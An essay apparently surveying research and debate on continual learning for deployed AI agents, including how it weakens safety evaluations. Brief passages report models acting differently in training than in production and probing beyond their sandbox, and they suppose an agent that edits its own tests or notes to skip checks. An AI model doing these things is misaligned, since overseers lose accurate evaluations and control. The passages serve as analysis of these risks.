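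The method gets harder as concepts accumulate. A theorem about rank, null spaces and determinants becomes very long when every term is written out as arithmetic, and the model would have to work through the long version each time it used the theorem. Byrnes grants that a model could in principle compute anything through its context window, since it could follow the steps of a general-purpose computer without understanding what they were for. His argument is therefore more convincing about what is practical than about what is possible.

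A second reply is that cached activations could replace weight changes. A model stores these activations for each token it reads so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. Like weights, they are numbers that affect the next forward pass, so a rich cached representation of "matrix" could do the job of a changed weight. The proof by Dherin and colleagues that a context acts like a temporary weight change supports this, although it also holds for gibberish. But information flows only one way through the cache, as it does through the layers. The richest entries come from late layers, and only late layers can read them. The critic who made this reply agreed that the bottleneck was real, but thought models might manage despite it.

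The same critic suggested that reinforcement learning could teach models to take better notes. A developer could reward a model for explanations that its early layers can use quickly, such as analogies to familiar subjects. The model might also learn to notice when it hasn't understood a passage and try another explanation. The critic conceded that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it. Byrnes doubts that any such training can produce a frozen model that learns the way AlphaZero does.

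Another reply questions how much the argument matters, without disputing it. Most work doesn't require building a new field, and the critic suggested that even fully automating AI research might not, because statistics, computer science and machine learning already supply well-developed concepts. Byrnes's own remarks partly support this. Asked about coding tasks that take an expert eight hours, he said that someone who had read two billion lines of code, about a century of non-stop reading, could do them without learning anything new.

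### What would settle it

The linear algebra experiment is possible in principle. A research group would train a model from scratch on filtered data, then test it without the textbooks, with them in the context window, with them in the window and a very large allowance for written reasoning, and after training its weights on them. A second model, trained on unfiltered data, would show what a good score is. Written reasoning should add little on questions that combine many new concepts if Byrnes is right, but scores should rise as the model writes more if his critics are right.

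The last condition matters because ordinary models learned linear algebra from a huge number of texts, and a few textbooks may be too little material for weight updates as well. If both methods failed, we would learn that the model needed more data, but not whether it should store what it learns in the context window or in the weights.

Byrnes wrote that nobody had run the experiment. Filtering linear algebra out of the training data is a serious obstacle, because it is used throughout physics, statistics, computer graphics and machine learning. Removing all of it would leave a model worse at many other things, so its failures might have several causes. An invented subject would be easier to use. Researchers could define each concept in terms of the one before it and measure how far along the chain a model gets, with and without written reasoning.

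Some researchers have trained transformers on the recorded learning histories of game-playing programs, and claim that the transformers learned how to learn. Byrnes proposes an easy test of the imitation argument, which is to cut off the recording well before the original program reaches its best play and check whether the transformer surpasses everything in the recording. One participant in the discussion offered a paper on such a system as a counterexample, but later agreed that its graph didn't show this. Another reported that a small recurrent network, trained on 50-step runs of a simple rule for choosing between gambles, kept learning up to step 100, which is a real extension but a very short one compared with millions of steps.

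The *Nested Learning* paper comes closer to testing language models on new material. Its models learned Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with little written material, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, the models lost much of the first language after learning the second. Adding components whose weights changed during use restored much of it, and a version with three levels of these components came close to the results for learning one language alone. This is evidence that changing weights helps models retain what they have read. It is weaker evidence that it helps them learn new concepts, because the models had already learned about verbs and cases before seeing any Manchu.

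### Models that write their own training data

A model can also turn what it reads into changes to its weights. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT gave an early demonstration, SEAL, in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). The model reads a passage and writes training material about it, such as a list of things the passage implies. A program trains a copy of the model on this material, then tests the copy on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. Reinforcement learning rewards material that leads to better answers, so the model gradually learns to write more useful material.

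In SEAL's main test with one passage at a time, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone and 47.0% after training on material that SEAL had learned to write. The passages were ordinary encyclopedia text, so this shows a model storing new facts, not new concepts. Applying many updates in a row also caused forgetting, with performance declining on earlier passages.

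*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that train a model on unlabelled test questions by rewarding whichever answer most of its attempts agree on, and others that train it on problems related to the one it faces. Most of these methods discard the new weights after one task or a fixed set of tasks. In 2026, systems such as CLaaS and ASCENT began to keep the updates as an agent moves through a stream of tasks. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA avoids a training run by using a second network that takes a document as input and produces a small weight change. Byrnes called this a cool idea but didn't count it as learning in his sense.

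### New domains and changing facts

Two studies from 2026 directly compare learning in context with changing the weights. The first, *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), defines continual learning as becoming more competent while the world changes. It divides the changes along two axes, space and time. Along the space axis, a model encounters new domains. Along the time axis, the task stays the same while facts change, trends shift or the agent's own actions alter its surroundings.

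Most of the experiments use Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, with its step-by-step reasoning mode turned off. The model goes through a sequence of stages, and each of eight methods may update it at every stage.

| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| GEPA | The instructions in the prompt, which it rewrites after reviewing earlier attempts |
| ACE | A playbook of tips, which it edits item by item |
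| SFT | All the weights, by training on correct answers |
| SDFT | All the weights, while pulling the model towards its own earlier version |
| GRPO | All the weights, by favouring the better-scoring attempts in a group |
| SDPO | All the weights, by favouring its own better answers over its worse ones |
| Cartridges | A small trained block of cached activations |
| In-place TTT | Some weights, temporarily, for each input |

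In the test on new domains, the model trained on 500 examples of software tool use, then 500 financial questions, then 500 biology questions. GEPA gained almost 40% on finance during the finance stage, then lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. SDFT was the only method that finished at or above the untrained model's score in all three domains. The test sets had only 50 to 128 questions, so small differences mean little.

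To study changing facts, Harrington and colleagues compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026, and tested each method on facts that had changed and facts that had stayed the same. GEPA scored best on changed facts, with 0.18 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for the first month's changes and 0.24 for the third's, but its score on stable facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Its reward came only from validation questions about changed facts, so errors on stable facts did not lower it. GRPO averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model on changed facts, with its largest gain, 6.2 points, in the second month.

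In the most striking result, SDFT's score on stable facts halved, from about 0.30 to 0.15, but this drop disappeared in a cleaner test in the paper's appendix. Many of the "changes" in the original data were only formatting edits, and the scoring gave no credit for partly correct answers. After Harrington and colleagues fixed both problems, SDFT did no damage to stable facts, but it didn't learn the changed ones either. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 on the last set of changes, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model, according to the figure given for SDPO. These results better support a modest advantage for reinforcement learning than the warning that self-distillation corrupts what a model knows.

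Reinforcement learning did badly in another test, where the signal was noisy. The model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. GRPO and both prompt methods got worse on future years, while SDFT's accuracy on them rose to about 62%. But each year had only 50 test reports, so 62% on one year means 31 correct answers. Random guessing would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

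Text-based learning looked better on chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, where each step depended on the last. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training the 8-billion-parameter model on a larger model's successful attempts raised its success from zero to 40.0%. These figures don't show which method is better, because the models differ and only the smaller one had a larger model's attempts to learn from.

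Harrington and colleagues conclude that prompt-based methods alone aren't enough in most of their settings. That is fair for GEPA and ACE, which condense experience into advice. But an agent can also keep the full record of what it did in its context window, as in the second study.

### Learning in one workplace

Mirtaheri and colleagues, at Apple and the University of California, San Diego, tested an agent that does a series of related tasks in one environment. The agent used Qwen3.5-9B, again without step-by-step reasoning. The 109 tasks came from four benchmarks: 22 repairs to the Python library xarray (SWE-bench Verified), 21 file-management jobs across simulated apps (AppWorld), 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory (ScienceWorld) and 44 fixes to faulty queries on one financial database (BIRD-Critic-SQLite).

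The agent made 16 attempts at each task, and these were scored before it could learn from them. To learn through context, it reread complete records of its earlier attempts, up to about 76,000 tokens. To learn through weights, it used GRPO to adjust a small set of added weights after each round of attempts. Each method ran on five different task orders. This table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded. For context learning, it uses the rule for selecting records that had the best average, which kept one successful attempt per task until the space ran out.

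| Tasks | No learning | Context only | GRPO only | Context and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python library | 13.4 | 33.4 | 21.8 | 37.6 |
| Apps | 57.7 | 78.2 | 61.3 | 74.5 |
| Laboratory | 15.6 | 53.2 | 31.8 | 58.1 |
| Database | 28.5 | 32.7 | 33.1 | 36.3 |
| Average | 28.8 | 49.4 | 37.0 | 51.6 |

Learning in context alone added 20.6 percentage points, and training the weights with GRPO alone added 8.2. Adding GRPO to the best context rule gained another 2.2 points on average, which is small compared with the variation between task orders, and it lowered the score on the app tasks. GRPO helped more consistently when combined with a weaker context rule that also kept failed attempts. It added 6.3 points to that rule and raised the score in all 20 combinations of benchmark and task order.

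Learning in the context window helped the agent even when the window couldn't hold all its earlier attempts. The oldest attempts were dropped first, and by the end the agent had room for records from an average of only 6.4 of the 21 earlier library tasks. It still succeeded in 39.4% of its attempts on the library, nearly three times the rate without learning.

The agent's logs show that it spent fewer steps looking up how the apps or the code worked when it had old attempts in its window, but it also skipped checks that the new task required. In one app task, it had to split a $119 electricity bill equally between four people. In the attempt that Mirtaheri and colleagues describe, the agent that learned through context alone requested $31.25 from each roommate and submitted without checking. When also trained with GRPO, it calculated the correct $29.75 and read back its requests before submitting.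 The old attempts seem to have supplied knowledge of the apps, and GRPO seems to have restored the checking. Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that the extra checks caused the better scores.

They also tested the records and new weights of some trained agents separately. On library tasks it had already seen, one agent succeeded 43.8% of the time with both its records and its new weights, 32.1% with the weights alone, and 23.6% with the records alone. On the app tasks, the new weights alone did worse than no learning. Some of what the agent learned had therefore moved into its weights, but how much depended on the type of task.

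Neither in-context learning nor weight updates work better in every setting. Mirtaheri and colleagues cite an online comparison in which weight updates outperformed in-context learning at following adversarial instructions. The agent in their own study worked in one environment, where a record of one task is likely to help with later ones. The model in the other study moved from finance to biology, so a prompt tuned for one subject could interfere with the next. The two papers also test different versions of a weight-update method called SDPO. One version compares pairs of the model's answers, while the other trains the model to match a copy of itself that has seen extra feedback. In the workplace study, SDPO alone scored 27.1%, slightly below the score with no learning.

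### Why the measurements don't answer Byrnes

The tasks in the workplace study required no new field of knowledge, so the success of context there does not refute Byrnes. A model trained extensively on Python and SQL already has the concepts it needs to repair a library or a query. It lacks local facts, such as where a function is defined or what input an app requires. The billing agent that needs to know about cents also lacks a local fact, and Byrnes agrees that a context window can hold such facts.

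The gains from GRPO don't support Byrnes either. The method took eight small training steps per task, or between 168 and 352 over a whole series, whereas he is talking about millions. In the logs, the main visible effect was more careful checking, a habit the model already had before its window filled with old attempts. Restoring that habit doesn't show that weights can acquire concepts that text can't convey.

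The thought experiment is little help to a company deciding how its coding agent should remember a billing system. The measurements favour keeping good records first and adding weight updates where they prove worthwhile. Byrnes's argument matters more for forecasts, such as whether a group of agents with frozen weights, sealed off for the equivalent of a century, could found new sciences. Agents fixing another query on a familiar database provide almost no evidence about that, so Byrnes could accept every number in the workplace table and still hold his view.

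## Reasons for letting released agents keep learning

A firm that uses a coding agent on its billing system may want better work from it in December than in June. People who think released agents should keep learning give three main reasons: the world changes after release, people get good at a job by doing it, and developers can't train a model on experience that only their customers have. Each reason supports some kind of lasting change, but none shows by itself that the change has to be in the weights or that the agent should make it without asking anyone.

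### The world changes after release

The argument from change is most precise in reinforcement learning, where an agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Most developers train such an agent, freeze it, and retrain it once its performance has dropped. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that this is the wrong approach in "measurable deployment", where the agent lacks the size, computing power or experience to find the best behaviour for everything it will meet, but still receives a reward after release that it could learn from.

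Their reasoning has four steps:

1. An agent can adopt any of a certain set of policies, which are ways of choosing actions. Its learning rule moves it from one policy to another as its experience grows.
2. If one policy within reach is best in every situation, the agent can find it and stop. A checkers program that has completely solved the game has no reason to go on learning.
3. Most real environments are far more complex than the agent, so no policy within its reach is best in every situation.
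4. If a reward still indicates how well the agent is doing, it can do better by continuing to adjust than by settling on one policy.

The third step relies on Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's "big world hypothesis". In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations of it.

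Behdin and colleagues list four sources of change, all of which could affect the billing agent. Its own actions can change its surroundings, for instance when other programmers copy its scripts and its coding patterns spread through the firm's code. Outside conditions can change, as when the firm switches from storing amounts in cents to storing them in whole dollars. Goals can change, perhaps because the legal department decides that reminder emails should no longer mention amounts. The agent can also face new situations, such as the firm's first Japanese customer paying in yen. Yen has no cents, so an entry of 1999 means ¥1,999.

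The paper's best real-world case is Lyft, the ride-hailing company, which in 2021 began matching drivers to riders with an algorithm that learns from the results of its matches. Each match moves a driver across the city, which changes the matches that are possible next. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, and Lyft earned over $30 million in extra annual revenue. Before the global rollout, Lyft alternated between matching methods in live use to compare them, which gives much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. The paper also cites Cursor's code-completion tool, which gets a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours and came to show 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The remaining case is the problem that robots trained in simulation often fail on real hardware, because friction and camera images differ from the simulated ones and joints wear out.

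None of these cases compares continuous updating with frequent retraining. Behdin and colleagues do, but only with two illustrative curves. Under periodic retraining, performance falls to a human-set threshold, jumps back up and falls again, while under continual learning it stays high. The paper's data come from a toy problem in which an agent swings a rod upright while rust builds up in the joint. One agent kept learning for 250,000 steps, and every 30,000 steps the researchers saved a copy and ran it without further updates. The later copies did as well as the learner when the joint was clean, but when it was rusting they got worse and the learner still kept the rod up.

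The size of such a gap depends on how fast the joint rusts compared with how often someone replaces the frozen copy. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is also a learning rule. For them, the difference is whether people or the agent decide when and how to update. By that standard, Cursor's code-completion tool and Composer are both examples of very fast retraining.

The four steps also concern the best possible agent, which a company may not have. A real agent can forget old skills or learn the wrong lesson, and freezing it may then be better. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", but a company has to decide based on the models it can buy.

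A bigger difficulty is getting a reliable reward. Lyft soon finds out whether a ride took place, but nobody scores the billing agent's script when it is finished. The programmer may accept the script because it looks right, and the first sign of trouble may be a customer's complaint to another department three weeks later. Behdin and colleagues count the acceptance of suggestions as reliable feedback, along with clicks and revenue. But acceptance doesn't measure correctness, since a wrong script that looks right earns the same reward as a correct one. They do limit their claim to agents with a trustworthy reward, and they admit that an agent with no reward has nothing to learn from.

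Language agents can also get feedback in words, which a pendulum controller does not. "These amounts are in cents" is far more useful than a low score because it identifies both the mistake and the remedy. The argument therefore applies to language agents only in part. Like Lyft, they operate in a changing world and need some way to keep up, but most of the feedback they get is better suited to writing a note than to adjusting billions of weights.

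### Learning a job by doing it

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known version of the second argument in June 2025 (Patel, 2025). He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy up transcripts and pick out clips for his podcast. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks and called their lack of continual learning "a huge huge problem". His human editors had become very good because they noticed small things, thought about what his audience liked and improved how they worked. He could rewrite a model's instructions as often as he wanted, but the model didn't improve in anything like the same way.

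Patel compared instructing a model that can't learn from practice to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing down what went wrong for the next student, who has never played either. No set of instructions would be good enough for any of them to play well. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does, for any white-collar work. He thought that if AI progress stopped in mid-2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

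Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. Sutskever said that a human being has a foundation of skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning for the rest. He imagines releasing something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who then learns to be a programmer or a doctor. On this view, deployment includes a period of trial and error, and developers should not aim for a finished product that already knows every job.

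The saxophone comparison is only partly apt. A beginner has to train her lips and fingers, whereas a model that edits transcripts already knows how to edit and lacks only Patel's preferences. Patel reports that after he had rewritten a few paragraphs of an essay, the model began to make good suggestions for the next one, but it bothered him that this understanding disappeared at the end of the session. He also found that Claude Code would undo an optimisation they had worked out together, because the summary that replaced the earlier conversation left out the reason for it. In both cases the model lost something it had already picked up, and better records might prevent much of that.

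Dario Amodei disputes how much models lack without continual learning. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Patel told him that models were perhaps seven out of ten at choosing clips, but that he still hired people for the work. Amodei replied that broad training and in-context learning might together be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and would at least get most of the way there. He pointed out that a person would need days or weeks to read a million tokens. He also said that Claude Code's lack of a year's experience at the company isn't high on the list of complaints he hears about it.

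Patel answered that programming is a special case, because the codebase is a written record of the work and few other jobs have one. Amodei took this as support for his view that if a model can read a codebase in minutes and then do what takes a new employee six months, the context window has replaced learning on the job. He is right about knowledge that people have written down, but a video editor's knowledge is harder to get, since nobody recorded why Patel cut one joke and kept another. Amodei suggested that an agent could study the old edits and ask the staff, which would work when people can state their reasons.

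Amodei also thinks there is a good chance that a single model will learn on the job within one or two years. Longer context windows might allow this, and he regards lengthening them as an engineering problem. Patel objected that windows had stayed at roughly the same length for about two years, and that users report worse results when they fill the window. In another interview that month, Amodei said he was sceptical that continual learning was necessarily needed, and wondered whether leaving it out might be one way to make AI systems safe.

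His colleague Sholto Douglas was bolder, predicting that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026, according to Transformer. With less than three months of the year left, the most widely used coding agents still keep their weights fixed between releases and rely on saved notes. However, the prediction includes no test for what counts as "satisfying", so Douglas could reasonably argue, over Patel's equally reasonable objection, that good notes qualify.

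In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that companies would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress. He thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. One reason for the longer wait, according to his *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, is that companies still put great effort into building examples and practice environments for particular skills, which would be unnecessary for a system that learned as people do.

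Other critics question whether learning has to look human. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares frozen models with good scaffolds to aeroplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Patel's June post that reinforcement learning from feedback at work could resemble how people learn, since people also notice what went well and adjust. He thinks models do this less well because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example. Both weaknesses are matters of degree, and he expects them to shrink. The first weakness is also the reward problem from the billing script, because an agent that wrongly believes it did well will reinforce a mistake.

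The argument from jobs is therefore strongest where success depends on preferences that nobody has written down and where small corrections add up over months. It is weak where the agent needs a fact that can simply be written down, such as how a database column stores money.

### Experience that stays inside one firm

A developer that retrained its model every week would still miss any data its customers don't share. *Position: Agentic Evolution is the Path to Evolving LLMs* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that privacy rules and company policies often keep feedback, proprietary data and sensitive conversations out of central training. A deployed agent could still learn from them locally. Continuous learning would also save effort, because an agent that worked out how to read a new file format could reuse the solution instead of working it out again each time.

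Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that calculates routine statistics from a cloud platform's logs. An update renames a field and nests some of the data, and the agent starts to fail. Retraining the model to fix one field name is expensive and may disturb unrelated abilities. If the agent instead saves a written record of each failure, it has to find the right record and work out the solution again. Lin and colleagues propose that the agent write a small program to convert the new format, test it, and keep it as a tool.

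They write π for the whole system, meaning the model together with its lasting notes, tools and tests. A component they call the evolver examines the evidence so far and proposes a change, Δ. A gate then accepts the change (*c* = 1) or rejects it (*c* = 0):

πₜ₊₁ = πₜ with Δₜ applied, if *c*ₜ = 1; otherwise πₜ₊₁ = πₜ.

The gate can be a set of automatic tests or a person who reviews the change. During a task, the agent can read its notes and tools but can't change them.

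Lin and colleagues want the evolver to be an agent because most existing methods follow a fixed rule, such as saving a note after every failure. A fixed rule can't distinguish a temporary network fault from a permanent format change, so the notes fill up with unverified text. An agent could diagnose the cause, decide whether it is worth fixing, and choose between adding a tool, editing a note and changing the weights. The paper also hypothesizes that the more computing power a system uses for this work, the better it will adapt.

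Privacy is a good reason to learn locally, but an engineer at the firm can see the same logs and write the same converter, so privacy doesn't justify letting the agent decide. The case for letting it decide is that it is cheaper and faster than the engineer, and that depends on how good the gate is. Suppose the billing agent keeps a test requiring an entry of 1999 to appear as $19.99. The test would catch a careless change in February, but after the switch to whole dollars in March it would block the correct change until someone realised the test was out of date. In Lin and colleagues' framework, the evolver can also edit the tests, so if it misinterpreted the new format, it could change the test to match its mistake.

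Private experience can also go into the weights. Google's cloud platform lets customers adjust its Gemini models by training a small set of extra weights, according to Transformer, although the method suits minor updates better than new skills. Lin and colleagues object that weight updates in general are opaque and hard to govern.

### A test with simulated bank customers

In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) measured how much an agent gains from learning this way, using 97 customer-service tasks from the banking part of the τ-bench benchmark. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory system they tested. A second language model played the customers. The agent could search about 700 policy documents, and it succeeded at a task if the bank's database ended up in the correct state. It went through all 97 tasks four times, with new conversations each time.

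The agent's weights stayed frozen. After each conversation, the agent received feedback and wrote one rule, in the form "when this happens, do that", which it could search for later. In one condition, the feedback was only whether it had succeeded. In another, the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, as an employee might see how a colleague resolved a ticket. The agent without memory had the same policy documents but kept nothing between conversations.

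| Model | Feedback it could learn from | Average success rate | Tasks solved at least once, out of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None | 6.4% | 13 |
| Mistral Large | Success or failure | 10.3% | 16 |
| Mistral Large | Success or failure, plus corrections | 17.0% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 24.8% | 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Success or failure, plus corrections | 39.7% | 62 |

When given corrections, Mistral Large gained 10.6 percentage points (95% interval 5.7 to 15.7) and Claude Sonnet 5 gained 14.9 (8.8 to 21.1). Learning from success or failure alone added only 3.9 points (0.8 to 7.2). These intervals account for the choice of tasks but not for variation between runs, because Tablan and colleagues ran each condition once. The difference fits the evidence from the billing script that a language agent learns much more from an explanation than from a score.

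The benchmark's scoring program supplied every verdict and correction without delay or error, whereas a bank would get some late, some wrong and many not at all. Even after receiving the right actions following each of its failures, Mistral Large succeeded on only 23 of the 97 tasks in the fourth round. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 48. From one round to the next, Mistral Large failed about a third of the tasks it had previously got right.

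The design also makes it hard to say that the agents became better at banking. They met the same 97 situations four times, so a saved rule could contain the answer. Tablan and colleagues reply that the agent still had to recognise the situation in a new conversation, and that each model did better when it read the rules the other had written. The second result suggests that the rules were useful beyond the model that wrote them. But late in the first round, the agents could already draw on rules from dozens of earlier tasks, and the success rate in that round was no better than without memory. Tablan and colleagues suspect that this is because the tasks have little in common. Whatever the cause, the agents learned what to do in particular cases, while Patel wants an editor whose hundredth video is better because of the previous ninety-nine.

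One result favours a more cautious design, in which agents read a frozen set of rules. Mistral Large succeeded 28.9% of the time when it read frozen rules written by Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 24% in the last round of its own learning. The comparison isn't even, because Claude Sonnet 5 is the stronger model. But a bank's staff could check a frozen set before any agent used it, and the agents would need no permission to write anything.

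### New versions, better documents and approved notes

People who object to self-directed learning can point to simpler ways to keep an agent up to date. The developer can release new versions more often, the firm can improve the documents the agent reads, or the agent can propose notes that take effect only when a person approves them.

| Approach | Will the agent know about cents on Tuesday? | What happens when the firm switches to whole dollars? | What it costs |
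|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly versions | No | The next version may not reflect it, even if the firm shares its data | The firm has to wait, and perhaps share private conversations |
| Better documents | Yes, if someone has written it where the agent looks | Someone edits the page | People have to notice what is missing |
| Approved notes | Yes, if the programmer approves the note on Monday | The agent or a person proposes a correction | Someone has to read every note |
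| Notes the agent saves alone | Yes, if the agent saves the remark and finds it again | The agent may notice, or may go on using the old note | Mistakes can go unnoticed |

Releasing new versions of a model, however often, works worst for teaching it about the firm where it is deployed. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, by nathom, explains this by distinguishing a model's general understanding of the world from its grasp of the present situation. If a developer trained its model on successful coding sessions every month, the model would get better at programming in general but still wouldn't know what had happened at a particular firm. Monthly versions work well for changes that affect everyone, such as a new release of a popular library, and the developer can test each version before releasing it.

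A line in a document is enough to record the remark about cents. The programmer can write it in ten seconds, and every agent and new employee can read it. Tablan and colleagues didn't compare their memory system with documents that staff had corrected after each failure, so a bank might get some of the same gain by keeping its manual up to date. But people write down only what they realize they know. The programmer mentioned cents only because she happened to think of them, and nobody will think of the yen until a customer complains.

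An agent that proposes notes can fill that gap, because it encounters the exceptions as it works. Approval catches false notes but doesn't ensure that the agent uses true ones sensibly. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up a saved note in conversations where it was irrelevant, while Claude ignored it. According to the essay, newer models should keep getting better at this, which would make notes considerably more useful without any change to the weights.

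If ten agents each propose five notes a day, someone has to review fifty for approval, and after a week that person will probably be approving them unread. The firm could decide which notes need approval by how much harm a mistake would do. The agent could save a note on where the test files are without asking anyone, but a person would have to approve any note that affects how much a customer pays.

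## What separating training, evaluation and deployment guarantees

A firm that reviews its agent's notes before they take effect does on a small scale what a developer does when it tests a model before release. Both treat changing the agent, checking it and using it as separate steps. This separation gives people three different assurances, and letting an agent learn in use may remove one of them without removing the others.

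Separating these stages guarantees identity, meaning that the system people use is the one that was tested. A finding that a model refuses to write malware is useful to customers only if they get the same model. Separation also guarantees independence, meaning that the test material hasn't shaped the system, so a good score reflects ability rather than familiarity with the questions. Finally, it guarantees traceability, meaning that when an agent does harm, an investigator can work out which version did it and who decided to release it.

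Even with all three, an agent may behave differently in use than it did in the test. Federico Cassano, who works on Cursor's coding model Composer, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a simulated computer from a real one, and that it behaves differently in training than in production. Short tests can also miss what happens in long runs. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that a new model often kept looking for ways to act outside its sandbox (the closed environment it was meant to stay in), where previous models would have stopped and returned to the user. Testing the same system that is deployed makes the results relevant to that system, but someone still has to show that the test resembles real use.

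### What each version of the billing agent keeps

The four versions of the billing agent differ in which assurances they keep.

| Version | Identity | Independence | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fresh start | Holds until someone changes the model, scaffold or tools | Depends on what the developer trained it on before release | Holds if someone logs the version and the task |
| B: one long session | Holds at the start, then weakens as the window fills | Holds after release if each test gets its own session | Holds if someone keeps the full transcript |
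| C: saved note | Fails once notes affect the work, and differently for each user | Fails if the agent keeps notes from the tests | Holds if someone keeps dated copies of the notes |
| D: updated weights | Fails with the first update | Fails if test tasks get into the training data | Holds for the version if someone saves every checkpoint, but the cause is hard to find |

Suppose the firm switches to whole dollars in March, and in April the agent bills a customer $19.99 instead of $1,999. With version C, an investigator can open the notes, find the old line about cents and see when the agent saved it. With version D, she would have to load saved checkpoints and repeat the request. If there are 60 nightly checkpoints, she can find the update that introduced the error in about six rounds by testing the middle checkpoint and discarding half each time. Each round would take several attempts because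 the agent's answers vary. If that update pooled thousands of conversations, she still won't know which of them caused the error.

### The argument that evaluations expire

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay of January 2026, by Fazl Barez, is mostly about identity. Its main argument has five steps:

1. A safety evaluation describes a system at the time of the test.
2. The result applies to the system people use only while the two are the same.
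3. Developers now freeze a model's weights and change them only in separate, controlled updates, so a result stays valid until the next version.
4. A model that learns continually changes its weights through ordinary use, with no new version and no new test.
5. The result therefore goes out of date as the model learns, and checks before release are no longer enough.

Barez imagines a government institute that receives model M, tests it and writes a report. If M learns from its users, they will soon be using a changed model, M′, and then M″. A finding that M gives little help with biological weapons would therefore have what he calls a half-life. Constant testing would let the institute examine the model people are using, but the model could learn from the tests and get better at passing them without getting safer, so the tests would no longer be independent of its training. The talk *What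 happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) makes the related point that many alignment methods assume a single static model. The speaker's slides, *CoLLAS 2025 keynote* (2025), add that models might overfit to evaluations that developers run repeatedly.

The second step is too strict. M and M′ can differ in billions of weights and still refuse the same requests. After an update, the old result is no longer a measurement of the system in use, but it may still be a good forecast. How good depends on what the update changed, and nobody has measured how long refusal test results remain predictive. The argument shows that we don't know how long a result stays valid, which is a problem for an institute that has to certify something, but it doesn't show that the result is worthless.

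There is reason to expect safety results to suffer under continual learning. Developers now do much of their safety work late in training, so little training follows that could undo it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage of safety interventions, and argues that continual learning removes it because updates continue after the safety training.

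The third step relies on trust even now. Barez concedes that today's model only "might be" identical to yesterday's, because developers disclose little about how often they update their models. Customers who use a model over the internet can't inspect its weights, so they have to take the developer's word that it hasn't changed.

### Whether only weight changes matter

Barez leaves saved memories and retrieved documents out of the argument because people can delete them, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

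Pacchiardi and colleagues disagree, although Barez is one of them. They point out that long sessions and stored memories already make a system behave differently over time and between users. Long sessions also cause some of the failures that people fear from weight updates. Accuracy can fall as the context grows, and a series of messages can lead a model to comply with a harmful request it had refused. Developers also use the released checkpoint to calibrate the monitors for a deployed agent, so a monitor can raise false alarms or miss new problems once the agent has changed.

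Being able to delete an agent's notes makes the harm they cause easier to trace and stop, but it doesn't keep the deployed agent identical to the one that was tested. Suppose the billing agent saves a note that reads "Skip the billing tests, they take too long." Anyone who opens the file can remove the line in seconds. Until someone does, the agent works in a way that no tester has seen, even though its weights haven't changed since testing.

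Saved notes weaken identity more than long sessions do. Version B starts every session from *z*₀, the system's internal state at release, however far its state moves during the day. Testers can run many long sessions from *z*₀ and expect the results to apply next month too, as long as the test sessions resemble real ones. Version C starts its hundredth session from *z*₀ plus whatever it saved in the first ninety-nine, so its starting point changes over time and differs between users. Version D's starting point also changes, and nobody can read what has changed. Weight updates are the hardest case, as Barez says, but test results can stop applying as soon as sessions no longer start from the tested state.

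A deployed agent can differ from the one that was tested even if it learns nothing. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, describe how outsiders get new abilities from an unchanged model by giving it more computing time, better tools or restricted data. One of their examples is Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger, and became the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Testing the model without those tools would not have measured what Big Sleep could do. Goemans and colleagues think continual learning will probably add a similar difficulty, because most current models don't change after release.

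### A proposal that gave up the test phase

In *A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence*, Mikolov, Joulin and Baroni (2015) proposed training and testing a machine together in a simulated world, where a scripted teacher sets tasks in simple language and rewards correct responses. They wrote that this setup "does not naturally support a distinction between a training and a test phase". The learner has to choose its actions well from the beginning, and its score is the number of new tasks it completes in a fixed time.

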